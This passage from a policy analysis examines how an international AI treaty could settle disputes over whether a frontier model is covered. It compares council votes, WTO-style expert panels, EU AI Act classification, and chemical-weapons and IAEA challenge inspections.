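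The Board has also been slow. Inspectors had reported the main facts by November 2003, but the Board took almost two more years to call them non-compliance, partly because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran. The delay had some benefit because Iran suspended enrichment for much of that time, but it also made the finding something to bargain with. A council could reasonably negotiate over what State B must do about M, but if it also negotiated over whether M solves 100 tasks, nobody would have reason to trust its next finding. After a two-year delay, M would probably no longer be important.

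Few delegates could judge whether 92 or 112 was the better score for M. Members of the IAEA's Board rely on inspectors for technical evidence about uranium. A council with two conflicting laboratory reports and no expert advice of its own would probably split by which country each member trusted.

Most states would have no seat on the council. The chemical weapons council has 41 members, which leaves 152 parties outside it. Article IX lets those involved in a dispute attend the special session, but under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the council would choose which other states could join its discussions. A small country that suspected an undeclared American model would need the consent of the United States before the council could act.

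### Model M before two councils

Suppose State A and State B are the only members of a council that decides by consensus, as the United States and China would be under that draft. State A rejects any finding that M isn't covered, and State B rejects any finding that it is. The council decides nothing, so the outcome depends on the treaty's presumption about training compute. But the two states also disagree about the compute, and they would have to settle that by consensus too.

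Recusal, where a member stands aside from a case in which it has an interest, doesn't work in a council this small. If both states stand aside, nobody is left to vote. If only State B stands aside, State A rules on its own complaint. Asking the technical body to decide wouldn't help either, because each council member can veto its decisions. Adding a third member wouldn't help while the council decides by consensus, since State B could still refuse to agree.

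Suppose the council has 41 members and needs two thirds of them, or 28 votes, to make a finding. Whatever the evidence, 12 members, including State A, will support the finding, and nine, including State B, will not. The other 20 will decide on the evidence, so State A needs 16 of them. If the evidence is good, and each of the 20 independently has a 75% chance of voting for the finding, State A has a 41% chance of getting enough votes.

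If the two disputing states stand aside, the result depends on how the treaty defines two thirds.

| Who votes | Votes needed | Needed from the 20 uncommitted members | Chance of a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 41 members | 28 | 16 | 41% |
| 39 members, two thirds of those 39 | 26 | 15 | 62% |
| 39 members, two thirds of all 41 | 28 | 17 | 23% |

The evidence against M is equally strong in each row. A clause that barred the disputing states from voting without lowering the number of votes required would therefore help State B, which needs only to prevent a finding. Many real members would follow a large ally or trading partner rather than vote independently, so State A would be more likely to win easily or lose badly than these figures suggest.

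With a simple majority of all 41 members, State A would need only 9 of the 20 uncommitted members and would succeed more than 99% of the time. But the same rule would make mistaken findings more common. If the evidence were weak and each uncommitted member had only a 40% chance of being persuaded, State A would still win about 40% of the time, whereas under the two-thirds rule it would almost never win. The choice of majority depends on whether the parties are more afraid of missing a covered model or of restricting one that isn't covered.

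The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website would make it fairly easy for its executive council to find a violation. The council has 15 members, decides most matters by majority, and can meet with ten members present. If only a majority of those present is needed, six states could find a violation. The draft has no recusal rule, so an accused state with a seat on the council could vote on its own case.

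The Chemical Weapons Convention bars both disputing states from voting when the council decides whether to stop a challenge inspection, but Article IX has no such rule for the clarification procedure. Russia sat on the council while other members were pressing it about Navalny. In a statement published by the OPCW (2022), Britain complained that Russia's actions were incompatible with membership of a body responsible for promoting compliance. An AI treaty should bar both disputing states from voting on findings and count the majority from the members still entitled to vote. Their allies could still vote, and State B has eight of them in the example.

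### Deciding coverage or adopting a finding

A council could leave the testing to experts and vote only on whether to adopt their result. That changes little if adoption takes the same 26 votes, because State B's allies can withhold their votes from an expert finding as easily as from the council's own.

The treaty could instead let the experts' finding stand unless two thirds of the eligible members voted to reject it. State B's eight allies would then need the votes of 18 of the 20 uncommitted members to overturn the finding. This would prevent a minority from blocking a sound finding while still letting the council reject an absurd one. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless a large majority of its executive council votes to stop it.

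One objection to relying on technical findings is that governments would fight over the choice of experts instead. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the council appoints the director-general and can recall him or her, so a technical finding would come from an organisation whose head depends on the governments it judges. A state that expected to lose a vote on a model might work years earlier to get a friendly director-general appointed.

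The attack on Iran the day after the Board's finding in June 2025 suggests a more serious objection. An official finding can help a government justify force, so member states may want a body that can consider that danger before a finding becomes official. This is a good reason to give the council some control over when it publishes a finding and how it responds, but a weaker reason to let it change the finding. If the council declared that the treaty did not cover M to avoid a crisis, other states with models near the threshold would learn that they could negotiate over their scores.

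Questions of wording, such as whether a model is "able to solve" a task it usually fails, are more suitable for a council, because the states that wrote the treaty have a better claim than the testers to decide them. Members would be tempted to pick whichever reading suited their allies, so the council should settle each question in general terms before the testers report a score, and apply the answer to every model, including its own members' models.

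The experts could then apply that reading to M, and the council could decide what State B has to do. State B's allies could no longer vote to block a finding, so State B would have more reason to challenge the experts. The treaty would therefore need rules for who appoints them, when a state may object to one, and whether anyone can review their reasoning.

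## Expert panels on the World Trade Organization model

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has rules on all three points for trade disputes. A member that thinks another has broken a trade agreement can take its complaint to a panel of three or five people who don't represent any government. The panel finds the facts and applies the agreement to them, as somebody would have to do for Model M.

### From complaint to ruling

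The procedure comes from the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, in force since 1995. The complaining state first asks for consultations, and must name the measure it objects to and the legal basis for its complaint. The other state has 10 days to reply and 30 days to start consultations. If they haven't settled the matter within 60 days, or 20 in an urgent case, the complaining state can ask for a panel.

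A complaining state's request for a panel goes to the Dispute Settlement Body, on which every member sits. The body takes most decisions by consensus, so a single objection can block them. But it sets up a panel unless everyone present agrees not to, which is unlikely because the complaining state would have to oppose its own request.

The accused state can still refuse once, because the panel becomes automatic only at the next meeting. On 24 November 2026 the United States objected to Brazil's request for a panel on extra American tariffs (WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). Brazil can get its panel by asking again on 17 December (Exame's *EUA bloqueiam na OMC pedido do Brasil contra tarifas de até 37,5%*, 2026). India refused a Chinese request in May 2026, in a case partly about tariffs on information technology goods, and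 the panel went ahead at the second request (EIN Presswire's *Panel to review Indian measures on solar, IT goods*). A refusal therefore delays the complaining state by a few weeks, even against a powerful opponent. On a two-member council that decides by consensus, State B could block a panel indefinitely.

The WTO's secretariat proposes the panellists, and the parties may reject a name only for "compelling reasons". If they haven't agreed within 20 days, either party can ask the director-general to choose. Citizens of the disputing states can't serve unless both sides consent, and in a case involving the European Union (EU) this rule covers citizens of all its member countries. Governments may not instruct panellists or try to influence them.

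The panel reads written arguments, holds two rounds of hearings, and sends both sides a draft to comment on. Its final report must give the facts it found and the basic reasons for its conclusions. The Dispute Settlement Body then adopts the report within 60 days unless a party appeals or every member present agrees to reject it. An appeal can cover only points of law.

Under World Trade Organization rules, a panel should report within six months of its appointment, or three in an urgent case, and never more than nine months after the Dispute Settlement Body sets it up. The suggested calendar in the rules adds up to between 23 and 34 weeks. Cases with a lot of technical evidence have taken far longer. The panel on the EU's approvals of genetically modified crops (*EC–Biotech*) and one on beef hormones that finished in 2008 each took 37 months to report. The parties can also agree to delay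 a report's adoption. China and Türkiye have repeatedly asked for more time before the adoption of a July 2026 report on Turkish measures against Chinese electric vehicles.

### Appeals to a body with no members

The WTO's Appellate Body should have seven members, but it has been unable to hear appeals since 2019 because the United States blocks new appointments. A state that loses before a panel can still appeal, which leaves the panel's report pending. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director-general, says that such a case "goes into the void", according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026).

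Appointments to the Appellate Body need an ordinary consensus, so they aren't covered by the rule that stops the losing state from blocking a report. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies. The United States refused again. It accuses the Appellate Body of creating rights and obligations that members never agreed to, and says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. In *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025) expect the paralysis to last for years.

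Some WTO members have set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), in which they promise to send any appeals among themselves to arbitrators drawn at random from a standing pool of ten. Cambodia's entry brought it to 62 WTO members with 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026), issued before Cambodia joined, lists China, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom as participants, but not the United States, India or Russia.

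By March 2026 the arrangement had resolved only two appeals, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. One was between the EU and China, over Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from suing abroad. Okonjo-Iweala argues that the number of appeals is the wrong measure, because what matters is that participants have given up the option of blocking a ruling by appealing to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body. Members also resolved disputes without any appeal, adopting five unappealed panel reports over two years and resolving eight other disputes themselves.

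If one powerful state can keep an AI treaty's appeal body empty by blocking appointments, any state that loses before a panel can veto the ruling by appealing. The treaty could avoid this by letting members of the appeal body serve until their successors take office, or by making the panel's report final whenever the body can't sit. WTO members are also discussing making panel reports final.

### New products under an old agreement

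The trade case closest to a coverage dispute was about computer monitors, television set-top boxes and printers. In 1996 a group of governments signed the Information Technology Agreement, which abolished tariffs on a long list of technology products. Over the next ten years, monitors gained sockets for video from sources other than a computer, set-top boxes gained hard disks for recording programmes, and printers began to include scanning, faxing and copying. The EU reclassified some of these products as consumer goods and made them subject to duties of up to 14%.

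The United States and Japan requested consultations in May 2008, and Taiwan followed in June, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative. *Panel Report on EC–IT Products* (Conconi and Howse, 2012) sets out both sides' arguments. The EU said that it had promised duty-free entry for computer equipment as it existed in 1996, and that a monitor that could serve as a television was a new product. It argued that if the parties wanted to cover new products, they should review the list together. Susan Schwab, then the US trade representative, replied that if the agreement covered only the technology of 1996, very few products would still qualify.

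The panel ruled against the EU on all three products in August 2010. It started from the ordinary meaning of the words. The agreement listed "flat panel display devices" in general terms that covered a range of technologies, and set no condition about what else the device could do. A digital video socket invented after 1996 therefore did not exclude a display from the agreement. The panel said that a government can write precise or even exclusive terms into its promise, and that a panel shouldn't add limits that aren't there. It also noted that the negotiators had known about monitors with several uses, which made this an easier case than one about a product nobody had imagined.

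The dispute over set-top boxes concerned the phrase "which have a communication function". The EU read it as excluding boxes that could also record. The panel disagreed, because a box that records can still have a communication function. The text also mentioned a modem, which in 1996 usually meant a device for telephone lines. The panel defined a modem by its function of connecting to the internet, so a box that did this through Ethernet or a wireless network still counted. But it accepted that a device could gain so many other functions that it was no longer, in essence, a set-top box. Customs officials would have to judge that product by product.

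The tariff heading for printers covered machines "of a kind solely or principally used" with a computer. The panel said officials should judge what a machine was for by its design, not by how a particular owner used it.

A panel that read State A and State B's treaty in this way would probably find that M is covered if it solves 110 tasks with tools and 90 without. The treaty covers a model "able to solve" half the tasks and has no exception for tools. Under the reasoning about printers, State B also could not exclude M by arguing that its company uses it only for translation. If the company cut M down until it could do little except translate, that version might not be covered, just as a device that was no longer really a set-top box would not be. But that test is vague enough that two careful panels could apply it differently.

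The panel was strict about evidence from outside the text. The EU relied on papers from the 1996 negotiations, but there was no evidence that the other governments had seen them. It also cited how members' customs offices had classified set-top boxes, but the panel found their practice too inconsistent to prove any shared understanding. If the states writing an AI treaty all assume that a model gets one attempt at each task, they should state that in the treaty.

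Conconi and Howse welcome the result, because companies invest more readily in new technology when they can rely on tariff promises. But they find it extraordinary that the panel treated the agreement's stated aims as irrelevant to what the promises meant. *Some Thoughts about European Communities and Its Member States*, an article in the *Global Trade and Customs Journal*, argues that the ruling created more legal issues than it resolved.

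The same reading may not prevail in an AI case. A broad reading of the 1996 agreement served the WTO's purpose of making trade freer, while a broad reading of an AI treaty would restrict State B's companies. State B could cite an old principle, which the Appellate Body mentioned in 1998, that a doubtful obligation should be read in the way that burdens a state least. The drafters could settle this beforehand by stating that the treaty covers new tools and methods.

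The EU didn't appeal, although the Appellate Body was working at the time, and the Dispute Settlement Body adopted the report on 21 September 2010. Conconi and Howse mention a suggestion that the EU's members were divided. The goods at issue were worth billions of dollars a year, but no government thought its security depended on them. The case took nearly 28 months from the first request for consultations to the report's adoption. About 23 of those months passed between the creation of the panel and its report, although the official limit was nine.

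### When the experts disagree

A panel of trade lawyers can interpret a phrase about set-top boxes but needs help with technical facts. Article 13 of the WTO's dispute settlement rules lets it seek information from any person or organisation, after telling the government concerned. The WTO's *European Communities and its Member States* (2010) reports that the panel in the monitor case asked the World Customs Organization for information. For scientific questions, a panel can also appoint an expert review group under Appendix 4. The group sends its draft to both parties for comment and then advises the panel, which is free to disagree. Panels have generally preferred to question several experts individually instead.

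In the beef hormones disputes, the United States and Canada challenged an EU ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. Most of the experts that the first panel consulted saw little risk if farmers used the hormones properly. But one, George Lucier, estimated that about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer, one of them from eating meat from treated cattle. The Appellate Body ruled in 1998 that a government may rely on a minority of scientists if they are qualified and respected. But it found Lucier's estimate too weak to support the ban because he hadn't based it on his own studies of hormone residues in meat.

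The EU then commissioned more research and claimed that it justified the ban. In the next case, the panel chose two experts who had taken part in the international assessments that the new research contradicted, and kept them despite the EU's objection. In October 2008 the Appellate Body ruled that appointing them had compromised the panel's independence and impartiality. It set aside the findings that depended on the two experts but couldn't complete the analysis itself. After more than three and a half years of proceedings, there was still no ruling on whether the new research justified the ban.

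An AI panel could easily make the same mistake. The people who ran the tests are best able to explain why one laboratory found that M solves 92 tasks and another found 112. The panel should question them as witnesses and take its advice from others. It should also ask prospective advisers whether they helped write the sealed tasks, or have worked for State B's company or one of its competitors. In a small field, this might exclude most good candidates. Appendix 4 makes an exception that lets a panel appoint citizens of the disputing states, though never their officials, if it can't find the expertise elsewhere.

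The hormones rule, which lets a government rely on a minority scientific opinion, would not suit a coverage dispute. WTO panels defer to governments on food safety because each member may choose how much risk to accept. If a panel judging an AI model only asked whether respectable scientists supported State B's score of 92, State B would in effect classify its own models. The panel would have to decide for itself which result is better.

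### Withheld evidence

State B might also refuse to give the panel its chip logs. WTO members "should respond promptly and fully" to a panel's request for information, but a panel can't search an office or fine a government. It can draw an adverse inference, which means concluding that the missing evidence would have hurt the side that withheld it.

The leading case is *Canada–Aircraft* (1999), in which Brazil claimed that Canada was subsidising exports of regional jets. The panel asked Canada for details of a loan agency's part in a sale to an American airline. Canada refused, arguing among other things that Brazil hadn't yet presented enough of a case to require an answer. The panel drew no inference from the refusal, and Brazil lost on that sale. The Appellate Body held that a member has a legal duty to supply what a panel asks for, even before the other side has made out its case, and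 that a panel may hold a refusal against that member. It said it might well have done so itself, but it left the decision to the panel's discretion, so the result stood. Brazil had to bring another case about Canadian aircraft financing, which it partly won in 2002.

A refusal to hand over logs is stronger evidence when fewer states without a covered model would refuse. Suppose the other evidence gives a 30% chance that M is above the threshold. If 80% of states with a covered model would withhold the logs, and 40% of states without one would do so to protect trade secrets, a refusal raises the chance to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.28), or about 46%. If the panel offers a secure way to check the logs without copying them, and this cuts the 40% to 10% but leaves the 80% unchanged, a refusal raises the chance to about 77%. An AI treaty should therefore let a panel draw a strong inference from a refusal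 only after the panel has offered State B a reasonable way to protect its secrets.

The inference should also be about whatever State B is hiding. If chip logs are missing, for example, the panel could accept State A's estimate that training M took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That would trigger the treaty's presumption, which State B could still rebut with a test. To avoid a repeat of *Canada–Aircraft*, the treaty could require the panel to draw this inference or explain in writing why it hasn't.

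### National security

State B could refuse on security grounds, which would be a better reason than trade secrets. The WTO's main agreement on goods doesn't require a member to provide information if the member considers disclosure "contrary to its essential security interests". The same article lets a member take action that it considers necessary for its security in certain listed situations, such as a war or another "emergency in international relations".

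For decades it was unclear whether a panel could review a state's claim that its security justified a trade restriction. The first ruling came in *Russia–Traffic in Transit* (2019). Russia had restricted goods travelling from Ukraine through its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. It argued that the panel had to accept Russia's own judgment about its security, and the United States, which took part as a third party, also said that panels could not review such claims. The panel disagreed, ruling that whether an emergency exists is a question of fact that a panel can check. A state has more freedom to define its security interests and choose its response, but it must act in good faith, and the measure must have some plausible connection with the emergency. The panel still ruled for Russia because it found that Russia's relations with Ukraine since 2014 were clearly an emergency.

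In December 2022, WTO panels rejected the United States' argument that national security justified its tariffs on steel and aluminium, because they found no emergency of the kind that WTO rules require. The United States said that the WTO had no authority to review its security decisions, and appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case.

Those panels were reviewing tariffs, and a panel would have an even harder task if State B refused to hand over information about M on security grounds, because it can't judge how sensitive the information is without seeing some of it. Almost any model above the treaty's threshold would matter to national security, so copying the WTO's exception would let a state withhold evidence in the cases the treaty is meant to cover. Arms control treaties usually have no such exception to their main duties. Instead, they let a state withdraw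 if its supreme interests are in danger, after a notice period (six months in the INF Treaty). An AI treaty could do the same and still protect particular secrets by controlling how the panel sees them. A state that wanted to keep M from being reviewed would then have to leave the treaty openly.

### How the European Union classifies models

The EU already has a legal procedure for deciding whether an AI model falls under stricter rules. Under Article 51 of its AI Act (2024), a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, the same threshold as in State A and State B's treaty. Such a model is classified as having systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk.

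Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a company has two weeks to notify the European Commission once its model passes 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or once it knows that the model will. In the same notice, it can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite the compute. If the argument doesn't convince the Commission, the classification stands. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on criteria such as its test results, size and number of users. A company can ask for a reassessment of such a designation, but only after six months and with new reasons.

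Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for classification. The Commission can then ask the company for documents. Under Article 92, it can also test the model itself or appoint independent experts, including panel members, to do so. It can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission, not the panel, makes the decision, and the company can challenge it in the EU's courts.

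Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold would be 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A similar threshold in a treaty would quickly settle most arguments about fine-tuned copies, though a small amount of training on dangerous material could fall below it.

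The Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2026, so there has barely been time for a contested case to arise. Any such case will be between a regulator and a company that wants to sell in the EU. The Commission can fine the company or restrict its model, but it has no such power over a foreign government. The Act also does not cover a model that its developer keeps off the EU market, as State B might do with M.

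Still, the alert would be worth copying. If independent experts could open a case about M, State A wouldn't have to make the accusation or reveal what its intelligence services know. The treaty should then bar the experts who raised the alert from judging it.

### A panel for Model M

Suppose a treaty between State A and State B has a roster of 20 people whom the parties approved before any dispute arose. They include specialists in testing models, engineers who understand data centres, and international lawyers. When State A asks for a panel, the secretariat draws five names at random. The random draw prevents a director-general from favouring a side, but it doesn't guarantee a fair panel. If six of the 20 would always side with State B, they have a 13% chance of filling at least three of the five places. The treaty could let each state strike two names before the draw. If State A strikes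 two of the six and State B strikes two of the other 14, the chance falls to about 6%.

Citizens of State A and State B couldn't serve on the panel. If the two states were the United States and China, this would exclude a large share of the world's leading AI researchers. The panel would then need outside advisers, chosen with the precautions that the hormones case suggests.

The panel would receive both laboratories' records for M, State B's chip logs and State A's estimate of the compute. It could have a neutral laboratory try to reproduce the score of 112. If the council had already set a general rule for how many attempts "able to solve" allows, the panel would apply it. Otherwise the panel would have to decide for this case only, and the council could adopt a different rule for later cases. Leaving the general rule to the member states should reduce complaints like the American ones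 about the Appellate Body.

The panel would also have to work much faster than the WTO does. This timetable is tight but probably manageable.

| Stage | WTO's official limit | Panel for M |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 60 days, or 20 if urgent | 10 days |
| Setting up the panel | At the second meeting | 2 days |
| Choosing its members | 20 days, then up to 10 more | 3 days |
| Evidence, hearings and report | About 6 months, or 3 if urgent | 45 days |
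| Appeal on points of law | 60 days, or 90 at most | 20 days |
| Adoption | Up to 60 days | 10 days |

State A would have an answer after 70 days, or after 90 if there were an appeal. The 45 days for evidence may be too short. The British and American institutes published a first assessment of Kimi K3's cyber skills a week after its release, so testers can work quickly when they have access, but nobody was contesting their access or disputing each task. A party could delay the case by weeks by objecting to an adviser or sending incomplete logs, so the panel would need permission to rule on the evidence it has when the 45 days end.

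Even 70 days is long enough to train another model above the compute line. In that time, the 5,000 H100s that State A suspects were used to train M would do about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP at half their rated speed. In the 28 months that the monitor case took, they would do about 1.8 × 10^26, enough for eighteen such models. The panel's ruling should therefore cover later versions that the company has trained from M. Otherwise, State B could reply that the model in question is no longer in use.

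Secrecy would be harder to fix than delay. WTO panels have to let each party see the other's arguments, and third parties with an interest in the case also receive the opening submissions. The Indian technology case had twelve third parties. State B won't give its logs to State A, let alone to twelve more governments. WTO rules let a party keep details confidential and provide a summary instead, but State A can't find a mistake in logs it hasn't seen. One solution is used in British immigration courts, where a security-cleared lawyer may see secret evidence and argue about it on behalf of a person who isn't allowed to see it. State A could choose such a lawyer, with a technical adviser, from a list vetted by State B. Both would have to work inside the panel's building and couldn't tell State A what they saw.

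Despite these problems, a panel has an advantage over a council because it has to give reasons. A council vote of 25 to 14 shows only which countries supported State B. A panel would explain in its report why it counted or rejected M's 20 doubtful successes, so a state with a similar model could work out whether to declare it. State B could also accept a loss more easily if the reasoning came from people not allied with State A, as the EU accepted the ruling on monitors. A government would presumably find it harder to accept a loss over its most advanced AI model than over a tariff on printers.

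Under the WTO's rule, even a badly mistaken report would bind State B unless State A agreed to reject it. Letting two thirds of the council overturn a report therefore seems safer.

A panel would be most useful when State B has made M available and the two states disagree about its score or about the treaty's wording. If State B says that M doesn't exist, the panel could ask for the logs of a named data centre and count a refusal against State B. But if State B hands over logs that show ordinary commercial work, somebody has to visit the data centre to check whether they are genuine.

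## Challenge inspections

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can ask the OPCW to carry out a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, to settle a question about compliance. No member has the right to refuse one. The treaty provides for inspection "anywhere without delay", but its detailed rules can give the inspected state several days before inspectors enter. This delay matters more for an AI model than for a chemical weapon because a model is much easier to move.

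### From the request to the report

Suppose State A wants inspectors to visit State B's data centre under these rules. It sends its request to the director-general and the executive council at the same time. The request names the point of entry where the inspectors will arrive, usually an airport, and gives the size and type of the site. It also states which rule State A thinks State B has broken, and why. State A can withhold the exact location until shortly before the team arrives. The director-general has one hour to acknowledge the request, and preparations begin once the request meets the formal requirements.

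The council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if three quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, consider the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of this Convention". Neither State A nor State B may take part in this decision, and the council's discussions may not delay the team.

Most of the later deadlines are counted from the inspection team's arrival at the airport. Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex sets these deadlines (see *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site).

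| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The director-general tells State B about the request and the location |
| 12 hours after arrival | State B starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after arrival | State B accepts State A's boundary for the site or proposes its own |
| 36 hours after arrival | State B brings the inspectors to the boundary |
| 108 hours after arrival | State B lets them inside |
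| 84 hours after entry | The inspection ends, unless State B agrees to extend it |
| 72 hours after the team's return | The inspectors submit a preliminary report |
| 20 days after the inspection | State B receives a draft of the final report |
| 30 days after the inspection | The inspectors submit the final report |

The long wait before entry gives the two states time to argue about the boundary. State A draws one at least 10 metres outside any building, and State B can propose another that encloses all of it. If they still disagree after 24 hours, State B must bring the inspectors to its own boundary by hour 36. The states can then negotiate for another 72 hours, which brings the total to 108, and if they still disagree, State B's boundary stands. For a site State B has already declared, the inspectors must reach the boundary within 24 hours.

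While they wait outside, the inspectors can film the exits, search departing vehicles other than private cars, and take air and soil samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide. They may not search people. If every step takes as long as the rules allow, the inspection ends 204 hours (12 + 108 + 84), or eight and a half days, after State B hears of it, not counting briefings.

Once inside, the inspectors work under managed access, which lets State B shield unrelated secrets as long as it still answers their question. It can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain listed chemicals, or ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. If State B withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the hidden item is unrelated to the suspected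 violation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting the inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

The team may not include citizens of either state. State A can propose an observer, who may advise the inspectors but sees only what State B allows. State B can turn the observer away, but the final report must record the refusal. The report must also assess how much access State B gave.

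The council then considers whether State B has broken the treaty and whether State A has abused its right to request an inspection. If it finds abuse, it considers whether State A should pay some of the costs. Both states may take part in this review. State B can hardly stop the inspection, but it may have enough allies on the council to prevent a finding against it.

### A procedure that nobody has used

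No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, 28 years after the convention came into force, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Governments rarely explain why they have not acted, so any explanation is partly guesswork.

Some states may have complied because inspectors could arrive at any time, though a violation that never happened leaves no trace. That threat did not deter Syria, so deterrence has not made the procedure unnecessary. When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, Bashar al-Assad's government was supposed to declare all its chemical weapons, and it declared 26 sites. A year after Assad fell, a UN official said that more than 100 other sites may have been involved, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify,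 Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Many of those may turn out to have had no role in the weapons program. But in May 2026 inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of munitions that Assad had hidden from them, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

Other members suspected Syria long before that. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) discussed the idea after the 2018 attack on the town of Douma, which killed about 43 people, but no member requested an inspection.

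Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari suggest in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that states don't use challenge inspections against a violator protected by a great power. Syria fits this pattern because Russia protected Assad. But Russia could not have stopped an inspection without persuading 30 other council members. States were also willing to accuse Syria openly, since they suspended its voting rights in April 2021 (TRT World, *Pressure mounts on Syria, Russia to come clean on chemical weapons*). If Russian protection deterred states from requesting an inspection, it was probably because of what Russia might do afterwards.

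Russia could have requested inspections of Western military laboratories. Western states would have found such a request hard to block, because of the same rule that would have stopped Russia from blocking one of theirs. Even a government with nothing to hide might not want foreign inspectors in its military laboratories for 84 hours.

Fear of a failed search seems at least as important. With more than 100 possible sites, a requesting state could easily have chosen the wrong one, and Assad could have presented the result as proof of innocence. Experts from his chemical weapons programme shared information about one location with undeclared items only in August 2025, after his government had fallen, and inspectors then visited it (OPCW, 2026).

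Members also had gentler options. The OPCW can send special missions without anyone invoking the challenge procedure. It has sent them to Syria, and to Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom in cases involving the use or threat of toxic chemicals. States also still ask for written clarification, as France and others did in March 2026, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)* (2026).

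Options gentler than a challenge inspection can fail if the suspected state doesn't cooperate. In the Navalny case, the OPCW's director-general said that a visit to Russia had not taken place because Russia set stricter conditions than other countries had. A challenge inspection would not have required agreement on conditions, but the state requesting it would have had to name a building. The states accusing Russia knew what had poisoned Navalny, but perhaps not where it was made. In October 2026, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* still accused Russia of repeated violations.

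States probably don't use challenge inspections mainly because they have gentler options, and partly because they fear a search would fail. Both reasons would apply to AI. State A would rather have State B invite testers than have to demand entry, and it would find it even harder to name the right building to search.

Disuse also makes the procedure harder to use. Some officials and analysts worried early on that it would lose its credibility if nobody tried it. By May 2025, 51 members had not designated the airport or other point of entry that every request has to name, and 107 had not told the OPCW which radio frequencies its teams could use. The secretariat still trains for challenge inspections, but most inspectors have to leave after seven years, so a whole generation of them can serve without conducting one. An AI treaty could require a few practice inspections each year in every large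 member state. These would maintain the teams' skills and make a visit look less like an accusation.

### North Korea's refusal in 1993

The IAEA's nuclear agreements give it a similar power. It can demand a special inspection of places outside its routine visits if it can't otherwise tell whether a country has declared all its nuclear material. It carried out one in Romania in 1992, at the request of a new government that wanted to clear up what its communist predecessor had done. As in Syria after Assad, inspectors had little trouble getting in once the government with something to hide had lost power.

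North Korea was a much harder case. It had told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times over about three years. American satellite pictures also showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold waste from the separation. In February 1993 the IAEA's director-general, Hans Blix, asked to inspect them, and North Korea refused, saying they were military sites unconnected to its nuclear programme.

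On 25 February the agency's Board backed the demand and gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which called on the country to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect.

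In 1994 the United States and North Korea agreed to freeze the North's reactors and put off the question of its past plutonium production until much later. The special inspection that the IAEA had demanded in 1993 never took place. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The IAEA did not demand another special inspection from an unwilling state for at least thirty years after 1993.

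The agency had good evidence, two named sites and the legal right to enter, but it couldn't force its way in. Its demand still had some value, because other governments could infer from the refusal that North Korea probably had something to hide. But they couldn't infer how much plutonium it had. If State B refused entry to its data centre, State A would have more reason to suspect State B but still wouldn't know M's score.

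### Votes to stop an inspection and votes to start one

North Korea refused after the Board had backed the demand. Under some voting rules, a suspected state can prevent the demand from being made. The chemical treaty makes this difficult, because an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes it down. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, instead allows an on-site inspection only if at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council vote for it.

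Scher and colleagues say they modelled their challenge inspections on the chemical treaty, but under Article X, paragraph 3 of their draft, the Executive Council must also approve each party's request by consensus, which requires a unanimous vote. The suspected state must then give access within 24 hours. During that time, officials may watch the site and search the people and vehicles leaving it. The requesting and inspected states must both approve the inspectors. No party has to accept more than 20 inspections a year on its territory.

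The draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It* website has almost the same text, but its Article X allows a majority of the council's 15 members to approve an inspection. The table shows how many members have to vote against an inspection, or withhold their support, to prevent it.

| Treaty | Rule | Members needed to prevent an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Goes ahead unless 31 of 41 vote against | 31 |
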